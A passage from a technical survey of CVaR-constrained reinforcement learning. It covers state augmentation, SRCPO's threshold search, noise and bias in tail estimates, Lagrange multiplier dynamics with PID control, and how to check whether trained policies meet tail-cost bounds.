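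The error arises because the algorithm assigns the tail before it selects the agent's actions. A real agent has to choose its policy first, and the policy then determines where the tail lies. If the agent declines, the entire lower tail comes from the gambling state, where the agent receives 0. But when the algorithm assigns the whole tail to that state, it compares the actions there by their means, which are 40 for the gamble and 0 for declining, so it selects the gamble. For tail shares below 0.6, it selects declining.

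Static CVaR needs a different approach, but Hau and colleagues show that a similar decomposition does work for VaR. With VaR, dividing the tail is also a maximisation, so the order of the two choices does not matter.

### Adding the cost so far to the state

Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 solution fixes the threshold $\eta$, adds the running cost (the discounted cost so far) to the state, and penalizes the overshoot at the end of the episode. Chow and colleagues use the remaining allowance, which carries the same information but counts down from $\eta$. Standard reinforcement learning can solve the enlarged problem for a fixed threshold and multiplier, and an outer search then finds the best threshold.

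A policy that sees the running cost can earn more reward under the same bound. Suppose that by the midpoint half of episodes have cost 20 and half have cost 0, and that all then reach the same junction. A shortcut there earns an extra reward of 1 but adds a cost of 10 half the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a budget of 20, the episodes that already cost 20 form the tail, so taking the shortcut in any of them breaks the bound. The others can always take it, since their total never exceeds 10. A policy that sees the running cost can therefore take the shortcut in half of all episodes, while one that sees only the junction can never take it.

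Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, note that the best policy for static CVaR generally depends on history, but that researchers often train policies on the plain state because this is simpler. This sacrifices reward, not safety, as long as the constraint still measures whole-episode cost. They also point out that the terminal penalty is a sparse signal, because the agent learns nothing about its overshoot until the episode ends.

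Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, spread this penalty over the episode. The agent receives no penalty while its running cost is within the budget. The step that crosses the budget is penalized by the excess, and each later step by its full cost, so the penalties add up to the overshoot. They divide each penalty by $\gamma^t$ to cancel the discount, which makes the total exact for undiscounted cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, this multiplies a penalty at step 1,000 by about 23,000, which would be hard for a critic to learn.

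Jiang and colleagues prove that for each penalty weight there is some limit $b$ such that the optimal policy maximises reward subject to $\mathbb{E}[(C-d)^+] \le b$. They call this a CVaR constraint, but it guarantees only that the CVaR is at most $d + b/\alpha$, rather than $d$. To ensure a CVaR of at most $d$ while allowing some overshoot, the constraint must use a threshold $\eta$ below the budget $d$ and limit the expected overshoot above $\eta$ to at most $\alpha(d-\eta)$. They used off-policy algorithms, but the same penalties could be added to PPO's reward.

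Among the on-policy methods, CVaR-CPO adds the remaining allowance to the state, and Canary adds the accumulated cost. CPPO, TRC and SDPO use the plain state, as does the off-policy SDAC.

### SRCPO's search over thresholds

Adding the running cost does not determine the threshold. CPPO and CVaR-CPO adjust the threshold gradually along with the policy, which can leave them at a poor local optimum.

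Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, the budget is 13, and only two policies are available. One always costs 10. The other earns more reward but costs 24 in a quarter of episodes and nothing in the rest, so its CVaR is 12. Both meet the tail bound, but the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression puts the steady policy within budget only for thresholds from 7 to 13, and the more rewarding policy only for thresholds up to 2. If an algorithm has settled on the steady policy with a threshold near 10, small changes to the threshold won't bring the more rewarding policy within budget, so local updates won't lead the algorithm to switch.

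Spectral-risk-constrained policy optimization (SRCPO), the method of Kim and colleagues, searches over many thresholds instead. It also covers other spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles with more weight on worse outcomes. CVaR weights the worst share $\alpha$ equally and ignores the rest, while other measures keep increasing the weight towards the very worst outcomes. SRCPO approximates these increasing weights with a step function and uses one threshold for each step up. CVaR has a single step, so its only dual variable is $\eta$.

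For each threshold, an inner problem maximises reward while keeping the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression within the budget. The policy's state is enlarged to include the running cost and the current discount $\gamma^t$. A risk value function gives the expected final overshoot above the threshold from each enlarged state. Its advantages predict how a policy change affects the constraint, as ordinary cost advantages do for mean cost. The update mainly increases reward if the constraint holds and mainly reduces the overshoot otherwise.

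The outer problem keeps a probability distribution over thresholds. Each threshold's score is the reward of its current policy minus a large penalty for any constraint violation, and the outer problem shifts probability towards thresholds with higher scores. Both levels learn at the same time. In practice, one neural network represents all the policies by taking the threshold as an extra input, and each episode uses a threshold drawn from the distribution.

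### What SRCPO's guarantee assumes

Kim and colleagues prove that the policies converge to an optimum of the inner problem and that the distribution settles on the best thresholds. The proof requires:

- finitely many enlarged states and actions, with a separate policy parameter for each pair;
- finitely many candidate thresholds;
- a policy that satisfies the inner constraint with room to spare;
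- learning rates for the policy that shrink at a suitable pace.

The first condition is stricter than it looks because $\gamma^t$ takes infinitely many values in an endless task, which makes the enlarged state space infinite even if the original one is small. The third condition fails for any threshold $\eta$ at or above the budget, since $\eta$ alone uses all of it. The outer search must rely on the violation penalty to rule out such thresholds.

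Convergence could also be very slow. For a slightly modified inner update, the proven bound on the reward gap after $T$ updates is at least $20/\big((1-\gamma)^{2.5}\sqrt{T}\big)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this expression falls to 1 only after about four trillion updates. The theorem is still stronger than Chow and colleagues' local guarantee, because it rules out poor local optima in the cases it covers.

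### SRCPO's experiments

Kim and colleagues compared SRCPO with five other methods on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on two simulated walking robots with three constraints each. They used $\alpha = 0.25$ and five seeds. On every task, SRCPO had the highest reward among the methods whose average cost was within the limits.

They suggest that this is probably because only SRCPO guarantees an optimum, but the experiments did not use the exact algorithm in the theorem. For a fair comparison, they removed the running cost from the inputs of both SRCPO and CVaR-CPO, so neither policy could adapt to the cost already incurred. The practical version of SRCPO also reuses data from a buffer of 100,000 steps, whereas CPPO and CVaR-CPO learned from 5,000 recent steps. Some of SRCPO's advantage may come from this extra data. SRCPO took almost ten hours to train on the point robot's goal task, about twice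 as long as CVaR-CPO.

The quantile version of WCSAC earned the most reward on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but its average cost exceeded the limit. Kim and colleagues attribute this to averaging the CVaR over states, which underestimates the static CVaR, but that can't be the whole explanation. The CVaR from each starting state is at least the mean cost from that state, so an accurate average over starting states would also have exceeded the limit. Critic errors, discounting or the use of old states from the replay buffer must also have contributed.

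The main comparison reports average cost, so it does not show whether any method met its tail bound. Another experiment, on the point robot's goal task, examined the distribution of costs over 500 episodes. At similar average costs, policies trained with CVaR had a wider gap between the median cost and the 99th percentile than policies trained with two measures that put extra weight on the worst outcomes. CVaR weights all episodes in the tail equally, so a few episodes with very high costs can be offset by many with slightly lower costs.

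### The tail of single steps

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* avoids the running cost by limiting the risk of a single step's cost. The step is chosen at random from an episode, where step $t$ has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so the tail is the worst share $\alpha$ of steps, not episodes. The method measures this risk with optimized certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures with a threshold formula like that of CVaR.

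For a fixed threshold, each step's overshoot depends only on that step's cost, so the wrapper can include it directly in PPO's reward without augmenting the state. This quantity makes sense when the danger is a momentary peak, such as excessive speed or force.

The CVaR of single-step costs does not measure how costs cluster in episodes. Suppose one policy has 25 costly steps in every episode of 1,000, while another has 250 in a tenth of its episodes and none in the rest, and each costly step has a cost of 1. If the costly steps are spread evenly over time, both policies have the same distribution of single-step costs. At $\alpha = 0.1$, however, their static CVaRs, which are computed on total episode cost, are 25 and 250.

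If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, and a share $p$ of steps have cost 1, the single-step CVaR at tail fraction $\alpha$ is $p/\alpha$, capped at 1. Limiting this CVaR to $d < 1$ is therefore the same as limiting the mean cost per step to $\alpha d$.

The navigation experiments use such costs with a limit of zero, which prohibits any violation. The table compares the constrained policies with unconstrained PPO on a point robot, using averages over the last ten evaluation episodes.

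| Task | PPO, cost | PPO, reward | Constrained, cost | Constrained, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 24.3 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 60.2 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 21.9 | 0 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.4 |

The constrained policies had no violations, but they lost most of the reward on the button task and more than a third on the circle and goal tasks. Every episode also began in the same state, with only small random disturbances to the actions, which is an easier test than new layouts.

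The experiments on running robots, which limited the average speed over the fastest 30% of steps, test the tail formula more directly. After training, the learned threshold matched the 70th percentile of speed over 100 test episodes, so the algorithm had found the right VaR for single steps.

In theory, the Lagrangian form is exact if some policy strictly satisfies the constraint for every threshold in a range around the best one. The navigation experiments do not meet this condition because no policy can have a cost below zero. The convergence proof also assumes that PPO almost solves the inner problem before each change to the multiplier and thresholds, but the implementation alternates between these changes and ordinary PPO updates.

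### What each method limits

The table lists the main methods by the quantity they constrain. WCSAC and SDAC are off-policy and appear for comparison.

| Method | Quantity limited | How the method estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| CPPO | Static CVaR of low returns, with a moving limit | Sampled episodes and a learned threshold |
| CVaR-CPO | Static CVaR of episode cost | Quantile critic and a learned threshold |
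| SRCPO | Static CVaR or another spectral risk measure | Quantile critic and a search over thresholds |
| TRC, SDAC | Static CVaR, if costs are Gaussian | Mean and standard deviation |
| SDPO, WCSAC with quantiles, ResCarry | State-averaged CVaR | Quantile critic at each state |
| *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* | CVaR of single-step cost | Sampled steps and a learned threshold |
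| Canary | VaR, through a worst-case bound | Mean and standard deviation |
| QCPO | VaR | Quantile critic with a Weibull tail |
| EVO | VaR, at a level that depends on the mean | Fitted Pareto tail |
| SteinGate | Smoothed frequency of expensive episodes | Comparison with a reference distribution |
| BCPPO, by Hou and colleagues | Mean cost, with a penalty for uncertain predictions | Disagreement between several cost critics |

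## Sampling noise and the penalty weight

In a batch of 20 episodes, only two fall in the worst 10%. If the cost of one of them rises by 200, the estimated CVaR rises by 100, while the estimated mean rises by only 10. With a budget of 25, that one episode can move the estimate from within the budget to over it by four times the budget. In a Lagrangian method, this error carries over into the multiplier $\lambda$ and can persist there for many updates.

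### How the noise grows as the tail shrinks

Let $m$ be the average amount by which tail episodes exceed the VaR, and $S$ the average of the squared excess. With the threshold $\eta$ fixed at the true VaR, the analysis of Tangri and Calliess implies that a CVaR estimate from $N$ episodes has variance

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\frac{S}{\alpha} - m^2\Big).$$

If the excesses stay the same size, halving $\alpha$ roughly doubles the variance of the CVaR estimate. For example, exponentially distributed costs with a mean of 7.6 have a true CVaR of 25 at $\alpha = 0.1$. With 20 episodes, the CVaR estimate has a standard deviation of 7.4, so estimates as far off as 18 or 32 are common, while the estimated mean has a standard deviation of only 1.7. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a CVaR estimate would need about 210 episodes to have the same standard deviation of 7.4.

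Sampling noise affects the policy gradient more. Tangri and Calliess prove that, for any policy, a CVaR gradient computed from $N$ sampled episodes without a critic has a variance of at least $(1-\alpha)/(\alpha N)$ times the squared length of the true gradient. With 20 episodes, the typical error is therefore at least 67% of the true gradient's length at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 157% at $\alpha = 0.02$.

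### Why the estimate is too low on average

Implementations do not know the true VaR, so many choose $\eta$ on the batch that they use to estimate the CVaR. Averaging the two worst of 20 episodes does this implicitly. Write $\hat f(\eta)$ for the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression computed on a batch. Its minimum can never exceed its value at the true VaR, and that value is correct on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_\eta \hat f(\eta)\big] \;\le\; \min_\eta \mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(\eta)\big] = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C).$$

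The bias is modest for smooth cost distributions. Tangri and Calliess point out that the expression is flat around the VaR, so a small error in $\eta$ affects the estimate only at second order. With exponential costs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate is on average 6% too low with 20 episodes and 0.7% too low with 200.

Ties between episode costs make the underestimation of CVaR worse. In 20 episodes of the 90/10 policy, the chance of no bad episode is 12%, and the chance of exactly one is 27%. The CVaR estimate averages the two worst episodes, so it is 0 with no bad episode, 50 with one, and 100 with two or more. Its average is 74, compared with a true CVaR of 100. With 200 episodes, the average estimate is still about 8% too low.

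Updating the multiplier $\lambda$ over many batches can average out noise in the CVaR estimate but cannot remove bias. If $\lambda$ settles, the average estimate equals the budget, but the true CVaR can be higher. For exponential costs and batches of 20, the true CVaR is 26.7, against a budget of 25. For a policy with one bad episode in ten, it is 33.6, a third over budget.

### Canary's comparison of three estimators

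Tangri and Calliess use this kind of analysis to argue for Canary's constraint on the mean and variance. They compare it with a sampled CVaR and with an indicator that records only whether each episode exceeded the budget. They measure relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. Under their assumptions, relative variance is inversely proportional to the number of episodes that contribute a nonzero value.

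Suppose a batch has 1,000 episodes, of which 900 have some cost and 10 exceed the budget. At $\alpha = 0.02$, 10 episodes are informative for the indicator, 20 for the CVaR and 900 for Canary's moments. As the permitted share $\alpha$ shrinks, the indicator and the CVaR have fewer informative episodes, while the number for Canary's moments does not shrink. Measurements on the IcyLake grid over 30 seeds followed this pattern for both the constraint's value and its gradient, even though the gradients used a critic.

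The advantage depends on most episodes having some cost. If only 1% do, all three methods learn from the same few episodes. Even if every episode has a cost, the batch may not be informative. Suppose 99% of episodes cost 1 and the rest cost 100. Every episode counts as informative, but the episodes that cost 100 account for almost all of the average squared cost, and its relative variance is about $98/N$, as if only one episode in a hundred counted. Tangri and Calliess rule out this problem by assuming that the costs of the contributing episodes do not vary too much relative to their average.

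Relative variance also understates the noise in a bound that grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. The next table gives the standard deviation of each estimate over 1,000 episodes with exponentially distributed costs of mean 10, using large-sample approximations. "Cantelli bound" means the square-root form of Canary's constraint.

| Tail share $\alpha$ | True CVaR | Noise in estimate | Cantelli bound | Noise in estimate |
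|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 1.4 (4%) | 40 | 1.6 (4%) |
| 0.02 | 49 | 3.1 (6%) | 80 | 3.4 (4%) |
| 0.01 | 56 | 4.5 (8%) | 110 | 4.7 (4%) |

Measured in units of cost, Canary's estimate is slightly noisier than the sampled CVaR at every tail share. It looks stable relative to its size because the quantity being estimated doubles and nearly triples. The theorem assumes that the gap between this quantity and its limit grows in proportion to the quantity, but a budget fixed at 25 does not grow with it. The relative measure is more appropriate for the gradient, whose direction matters more than its length.

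Canary's estimate is also biased downward. Squaring a noisy mean overstates the square of the true mean on average, and the constraint subtracts this term. With 20 episodes, the bias is about 5% of the variance term.

### One bad batch in the multiplier

With a tail bound, the usual gradient-ascent update of the multiplier uses the estimated CVaR in place of the mean cost:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \kappa\,(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha - d)\big).$$

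The following sequence uses batches of 20 episodes, $\alpha = 0.1$, a budget of 25 and a learning rate $\kappa$ of 0.01. The costs are invented, but the multipliers follow from the formula.

| Batch | Two worst costs | Estimated CVaR | $\lambda$ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 20 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 230, 20 | 125 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 10, 6 | 8 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 4, 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 4, 0 | 2 | 0.57 |
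| 6 | 6, 2 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 12, 8 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 28, 22 | 25 | 0.21 |

After one unlucky episode in the second batch, the objective weights cost six times as heavily as before. The policy then gives up reward to avoid hazards. Its tail cost falls far below the budget, but the penalty weight $\lambda$ takes five more batches, or 100,000 steps, to return to its old level. With a limit on mean cost, the same episode would have raised $\lambda$ by only 0.1.

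The recovery is slow because costs cannot be negative. An estimate can therefore fall at most 25 below the budget, and $\lambda$ can fall by at most 0.25 per batch. If an episode has 1,000 steps and each costs at most 1, the estimate can be up to 975 above the budget, so $\lambda$ can rise 39 times as fast as it can fall.

### Lag, overshoot and the clip at zero

Even without noise, gradient ascent tends to overshoot. Apart from the clip at zero, $\lambda$ is its starting value plus $\kappa$ times the sum of all past violations, which control engineers call integral control. $\lambda$ keeps rising while the tail cost is above the budget, so it peaks just as the cost comes down to the budget. The penalty is then strongest when the policy no longer needs to improve, and the cost continues to fall. $\lambda$ then decreases, reaching its lowest value as the cost climbs back to the budget. A smaller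 learning rate slows these swings but also delays the response to a real danger.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, describe the same lag and object that a Lagrangian method applies no penalty until the policy violates its limit. This is true only when $\lambda$ is zero. After a violation, $\lambda$ stays positive for some time even once the policy is back within its limit, as in batches 3 to 7 above.

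Clipping $\lambda$ at zero is necessary because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for incurring cost. It also keeps $\lambda$ from falling far below zero during a long safe period, which would delay its response to the next violation. But when the estimates are noisy, clipping can penalize a policy that stays within the budget on average. If the estimates alternate between 0 and 40, their average is 20, which meets the budget. Starting from zero, $\lambda$ rises to 0.15 after each high estimate and returns to zero after each low one. Because the clip discards part of each decrease, the policy still carries a penalty half the time.

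A high multiplier can also come from real violations early in training, as Kim and Oh suggested for WCSAC. WCSAC's critic predicts the tail, so its multiplier does not depend on two sampled episodes, but an untrained policy drives into many hazards and the multiplier accumulates every excess. Kim and Oh blamed sampling noise for the failures of PG-CVaR and CPPO, and the arithmetic is consistent with that explanation too. But unlike those two methods, TRC estimates the tail from moments and keeps no multiplier between updates, so it is unclear from its better results which difference helped.

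### PID control and anti-windup

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added two terms to the integral. With $e_k$ for the measured cost minus the budget at update $k$, a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller sets

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{j\le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big).$$

The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears with it. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the violation has accumulated. Adding these terms to the integral term reportedly reduced oscillation and violations, but that work constrained the mean cost rather than its CVaR.

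For a noisy tail estimate, the proportional term is more useful to add than the derivative term. In the example, let $K_P = 0.008$, $K_I = 0.002$ and $K_D = 0$, with a stored sum of 100, so that $\lambda$ again starts at 0.20. The bad batch still raises $\lambda$ to 1.20, but if the next estimate is again 8, $\lambda$ falls immediately to 0.23 because the bad batch now affects it only through the small integral term. The derivative term is riskier because the difference between two independent estimates has twice the variance of one, so the term amplifies sampling noise unless the algorithm smooths the estimates first.

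Storing a separate sum creates a problem called wind-up. Suppose that the estimates stay 20 below the budget for 50 batches. $\lambda$ is zero throughout, but the sum falls from zero to −1,000. If the policy then exceeds the budget by 100 in every batch, $\lambda$ stays at zero for the first six batches. Anti-windup prevents this by freezing the sum whenever $\lambda$ is at a boundary and the error would push $\lambda$ past it.

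Hou and colleagues tested anti-windup by removing it from BCPPO. The table shows the cost per step in the worst of 20 test episodes, averaged over five training runs of 500,000 steps, with one standard deviation.

| Task | With anti-windup | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 0.414 ± 0.325 | 0.668 ± 0.165 |
| Push | 0.515 ± 0.454 | 0.554 ± 0.378 |
| Hopper | 0.007 ± 0.005 | 0.008 ± 0.008 |

The worst episodes had higher costs without it on all three tasks, but the difference was large only on the button task, and even there it was about one and a half standard errors. BCPPO's multiplier also responds to the mean cost, so the experiment is weak evidence about a controller driven by CVaR. Wind-up at zero is a plausible cause of the difference, because $\lambda$ was positive in only 7.6% of logged updates in BCPPO's longer runs on the button task.

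Anti-windup may be unusually important for BCPPO's controller as printed, because the formula adds the three PID terms to the *previous* value of $\lambda$ instead of setting $\lambda$ to their sum. Over repeated updates, the derivative term then acts as a proportional term, the proportional term as ordinary gradient ascent, and the integral term as a sum of sums. The controller can keep raising $\lambda$ after the cost has returned to the budget, because each update still adds the accumulated excess. If the code follows the formula, only the derivative term damps oscillation, and its default gain is a quarter of the proportional term's.

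### Averaging over past episodes

Another remedy is to compute the CVaR from more than one batch. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) update $\lambda$ with the CVaR of a sliding window of recent episode costs. Their off-policy method, SL-SAC, has a quantile critic, but they don't use it to update $\lambda$, so that its errors cannot hide a violation. WCSAC lacks this safeguard and treated unsafe policies as safe in Yang's navigation tasks.

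At $\alpha = 0.1$, a window of 100 episodes has ten in the tail, which reduces both the noise and the downward bias. The window helps the multiplier less, because it counts each episode in several updates. With 20 new episodes per batch, an episode whose cost is 200 higher raises the estimate by 20 instead of 100, but it does so for five updates, so its total effect on $\lambda$ is the same.

The window makes matters worse when a whole batch of episodes is bad. Suppose 20 episodes each have a cost of 200 and the policy then recovers completely. Without a window, the estimate is 200 once, and $\lambda$ rises by 1.75. With the window, those episodes fill the tail until they drop out of the window, so the estimate is 200 five times in a row and $\lambda$ rises by 8.75. A windowed CVaR rises as soon as the policy gets worse but falls only after the old failures are gone. Averaging the separate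 batch estimates would avoid this asymmetry but keep the bias of small batches.

A window can also be too short to help. In one group of off-policy experiments, Tetteh and Fleming updated the multiplier from the last ten training episodes, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ the tail contained only the highest-cost episode. On the point robot's goal task, none of the tested settings met the tail bound, and return collapsed as the penalty grew. Noise may have contributed, but methods without a CVaR-driven multiplier also failed on this task, so noise was not the only obstacle.

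### Fixed weights and updates without memory

With a fixed $\lambda$, a bad batch disturbs one policy gradient but does not change the penalty weight for later updates. Tetteh and Fleming chose a fixed weight for their off-policy algorithm after comparing it with an adaptive multiplier on the Ant running task. The adaptive run had a training return of 2,715 after 688,000 steps, but its final policy had a return of −628 and a CVaR of 6.1. The fixed weight gave an average return of 2,656 and a CVaR of 0.9. The adaptive run's final policy looks like the timid policy in the example, safe but useless. However, the comparison used only one adaptive run and three fixed-weight runs, and Tetteh and Fleming decline to generalise from it.

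A fixed weight also doesn't enforce the constraint. The budget has no effect on training, so someone has to find a weight that keeps the policy within it. Tetteh and Fleming used weights of 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation and 20 to 30 for running, partly because the two tasks' rewards have different scales.

Trust-region methods such as CPO, TRC and Canary enforce the cost budget without carrying a multiplier from one update to the next. They solve for the weight on cost at every update, so an estimate that is 100 too high affects one step, and the trust region limits the size of that step. However, if the estimate is so high that no permitted step appears to satisfy the constraint, the method takes a recovery step that ignores reward. Solving for the weight again also doesn't remove bias in the estimate, which affects every update in the same way.

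Yang and colleagues remove the persistent multiplier with a barrier, a penalty that grows as the policy approaches its limit. Let $g$ be the predicted cost minus the budget, so that $g$ is negative for a safe policy. The slope of their barrier acts as a multiplier:

$$\lambda(g) = \begin{cases} -1/(\tau g) & \text{if } g \le -1/\tau^2, \\ \tau & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 5$ and $g$ measured as a share of the budget, the weight is 0.4 when half the budget is unused and 2 when a tenth is unused, and it never exceeds 5. One bad batch could push the weight to this cap, but the next batch would bring it down again. The method also penalizes safe policies, which keeps them some distance inside the limit. Yang and colleagues developed it for mean costs. With a tail estimate, small errors near the limit would cause large changes in the weight, because the barrier is steep there.

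Canary's experiments provide some indirect evidence on how a multiplier's memory affects the steadiness of training. Tangri and Calliess measured how much each run's share of over-budget episodes varied in the second half of training. On EcoAnt, where CPO and CPPO had similar average violation rates, the standard deviation was 0.4 percentage points for CPO and 2.1 for CPPO, which has a persistent multiplier. On PointGoal the order was reversed, with 3.1 points for CPO and 2.2 for CPPO. Canary varied least on every task, by 0.1 to 0.7 points, partly because its violation rates were lower. Removing the multiplier's memory does not guarantee steady behaviour when the estimate depends on a handful of episodes, as CPO's over-budget indicator does.

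### Using more of each batch in the gradient

All of these remedies leave the tail gradient as noisy as before. Researchers working on maximising the lower tail of reward have recently tried to improve the gradient itself. Luo and Delage identify two faults in the usual sampled gradient besides its small sample size. It ignores successful episodes, so the policy learns little about what to do instead of failing. It also vanishes if all the worst episodes have the same return, because it weights each episode by how far its return falls below the batch's VaR, and that distance is then zero.

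The second fault also occurs with costs. If a batch of 20 episodes from the 90/10 policy contains three or more that cost 100, the batch VaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 100. No episode exceeds it, so the tail gradient is zero. This happens in about a third of batches, the ones with the most episodes that cost 100. A threshold that moves gradually, as in CPPO, is less prone to this problem.

CVaR is the average of the VaRs across the tail, so Luo and Delage's remedy mixes the sampled CVaR gradient with a gradient for those VaRs, which a quantile critic can estimate from every step of every episode. Suppose the critic estimates the VaR of future return at 20 for $\alpha = 0.1$. If an action leads to a state where 30% of predicted outcomes, counting the reward just received, fall below 20, its one-step advantage is $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$; if none do, it is $+0.1$. The policy therefore learns which actions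 avoid the tail even from successful episodes. As the episode proceeds, the method tracks the reward already earned and adjusts the quantile level to match.

The experiments with the mixture used 20 episodes per update and ten seeds. In a maze at $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortest route crosses a square whose reward varies widely, and a longer route avoids it. The plain CVaR gradient failed to learn because the worst returns were all alike during exploration, while the mixture quickly settled on the safe route. In a lunar-landing task at $\alpha = 0.2$, where one half of the ground had noisy rewards, only the mixture learned to land on the other half almost every time. In a pendulum task, the plain gradient learned to avoid the noisy region, but slowly.

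*Return Capping*, one of the baselines, turns the tail objective into ordinary rewards. With $k_t$ for the reward earned up to step $t$ and $q$ for the VaR of the best policy, each step earns

$$\min(k_t, q) - \min(k_{t-1}, q).$$

Apart from a constant, these amounts add up to the episode's return capped at $q$, so standard critics can learn from all the data. The method earned high returns in all three of Luo and Delage's tasks but did not reliably learn the cautious behaviour. It also needs $q$, which is known in the maze but not in most problems.

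Return capping applies to a cost constraint almost unchanged. Replacing reward with negative cost and $q$ with $-\eta$ gives a penalty of $\max(y_t,\eta) - \max(y_{t-1},\eta)$, where $y_t$ is the running cost. With $\eta = 20$ and running costs of 15, 18, 25 and 30, the penalties at the last three steps are 0, 5 and 5. They sum to 10, which is the overshoot in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, so this method is close to the step-by-step penalty of Jiang and colleagues. The threshold is easier to find than in the reward problem because the VaR cannot exceed the CVaR, and so lies between zero and the budget for any policy that meets the tail bound.

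One could also reverse the quantile gradient to target high costs, but Luo and Delage test it only as an objective. The gain would probably be smaller under a constraint, because the reward part of the update already learns from successful episodes. They also suggest reducing the weight on the quantile term over time, so that training ends with the ordinary CVaR gradient. In a constrained problem, that would restore the noisiest gradient just when the policy is close to the constraint limit.

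Neither method makes $\lambda$ more reliable. A better gradient helps the policy reduce its tail cost, but the update to $\lambda$ depends on whether that cost is above or below 25. If the algorithm estimates the cost from the latest 20 episodes, the estimate still depends on the worst two.

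## Checking whether trained policies meet the tail bound

An on-policy method has to estimate the tail from a few episodes during training because the policy soon changes. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, testers can run it for many more episodes, average the worst share $\alpha$ of the observed costs, and compare the result with the budget. This test does not need a Gaussian formula, a critic or a learned threshold, but few papers on CVaR constraints include it.

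### What a valid check needs

An observed tail average is good evidence about a tail bound if:

- the cost is the one in the constraint, in the same units;
- training has ended, and every episode runs until it terminates or reaches the time limit;
- the layouts and starting states are new, and nobody has used them to choose between policies;
- the policy acts as it will in use;
- enough episodes fall in the tail;
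- each training run has its own result, reported together with its return.

Even measuring cost in different units can change which episodes count as worst. Hou and colleagues divide each episode's cost by its length, so a robot that falls after 100 steps with a cost of 10 gets the same score as one that runs for 1,000 steps with a cost of 100. *TRC* changes the cost itself, using a smooth function of distance in training and a count of hazard entries in testing.

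A policy can also face different conditions in use than in testing. The navigation policy of He and colleagues collided in 1.7% of simulated runs, but in 8% of 500 trials on a physical robot in a laboratory with the same layout.

The average over training runs can meet the tail bound even when one run violates it. Tetteh and Fleming therefore call a method safe on a task only if every run meets the bound. In their tests on the Hopper running task, PPO-Lagrangian had an average CVaR of 18, within the budget of 25, but at least one of its three runs exceeded the budget. Their own off-policy method had an average CVaR of 10.7 on Walker2d, but one of its five runs reached 28.3.

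A large spread between runs is a warning sign when a paper gives only averages. On the point robot's goal task, Hou and colleagues report a tail cost per step of 0.173 for BCPPO, with a standard deviation of 0.361 over five runs. Costs cannot be negative, so these figures are possible only if one run accounts for about nine tenths of the total. Keswani and colleagues report a mean cost of 12.5 on Hopper for SL-SAC, with a spread of 23.4. They call the spread a standard error, but the standard error of five non-negative values cannot exceed their mean. If 23.4 is the standard deviation across runs, at least one run had a mean cost above 47, nearly twice the budget.

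### Where training and testing differ

Most implementations discount costs when training their critics, while tests usually add up costs without discounting. Discounting changes both the scale of the costs and which episodes rank as worst. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an episode that costs 1 at each of its first 20 steps has a discounted cost of 18. An episode that costs 1 at each of 100 steps, starting at step 400, has a discounted cost of 1.1. The second episode's total cost is five times as high, but a method that limits the discounted tail would give it almost no weight.

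He et al. acknowledge this mismatch in their method and call the effect mild, although the last of their 300 steps is weighted only 5% as much as the first.

Training and testing can also differ in how the policy chooses actions. In training, the policy usually samples actions from a distribution, and the constraint applies to the resulting costs. Tetteh and Fleming, Hou and colleagues, and Keswani and colleagues all test with deterministic actions, normally the mean of that distribution, which can lead to quite different costs. Sampled actions can push a robot into a hazard that the mean action would avoid, but they can also free it from a corner where the mean action would keep it stuck. Testing with mean actions is correct if the robot will use them, but it gives weaker evidence about whether the algorithm enforced its constraint in training.

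The gap is wider if a third policy gathers the data. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), which is an off-policy extension of WCSAC. During training, ORAC uses the disagreement between its critics to shift each action towards those that might earn a high reward or have a low tail cost. The final policy acts without this shift, so costs incurred during training do not show how it will behave.

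Checking the tail bound requires observed costs, because a critic's predictions can be wrong. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in a critic's CVaR is at most $e/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $e$ is the root-mean-square error of its quantiles. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and $e = 5$, the bound allows an error of almost 16 in the CVaR. Measuring $e$ also requires comparing the critic's predictions with real outcomes.

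### An audit of five algorithms that limit the mean

Tetteh and Fleming ran the same test on five standard algorithms, all of which limit expected cost. Two have not come up so far. SAC-Lagrangian is an off-policy method, and FOCOPS is an on-policy method that solves CPO's problem with first-order gradients. The three tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium. In PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, a point robot must reach goals among hazards. In PointButton1, it must press the right button while avoiding obstacles, some of which move.

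Each final policy ran for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, taking mean actions, with a new layout in each episode and a cost budget of 25. The tail estimate is the average of the ten highest episode costs in each run, averaged over runs.

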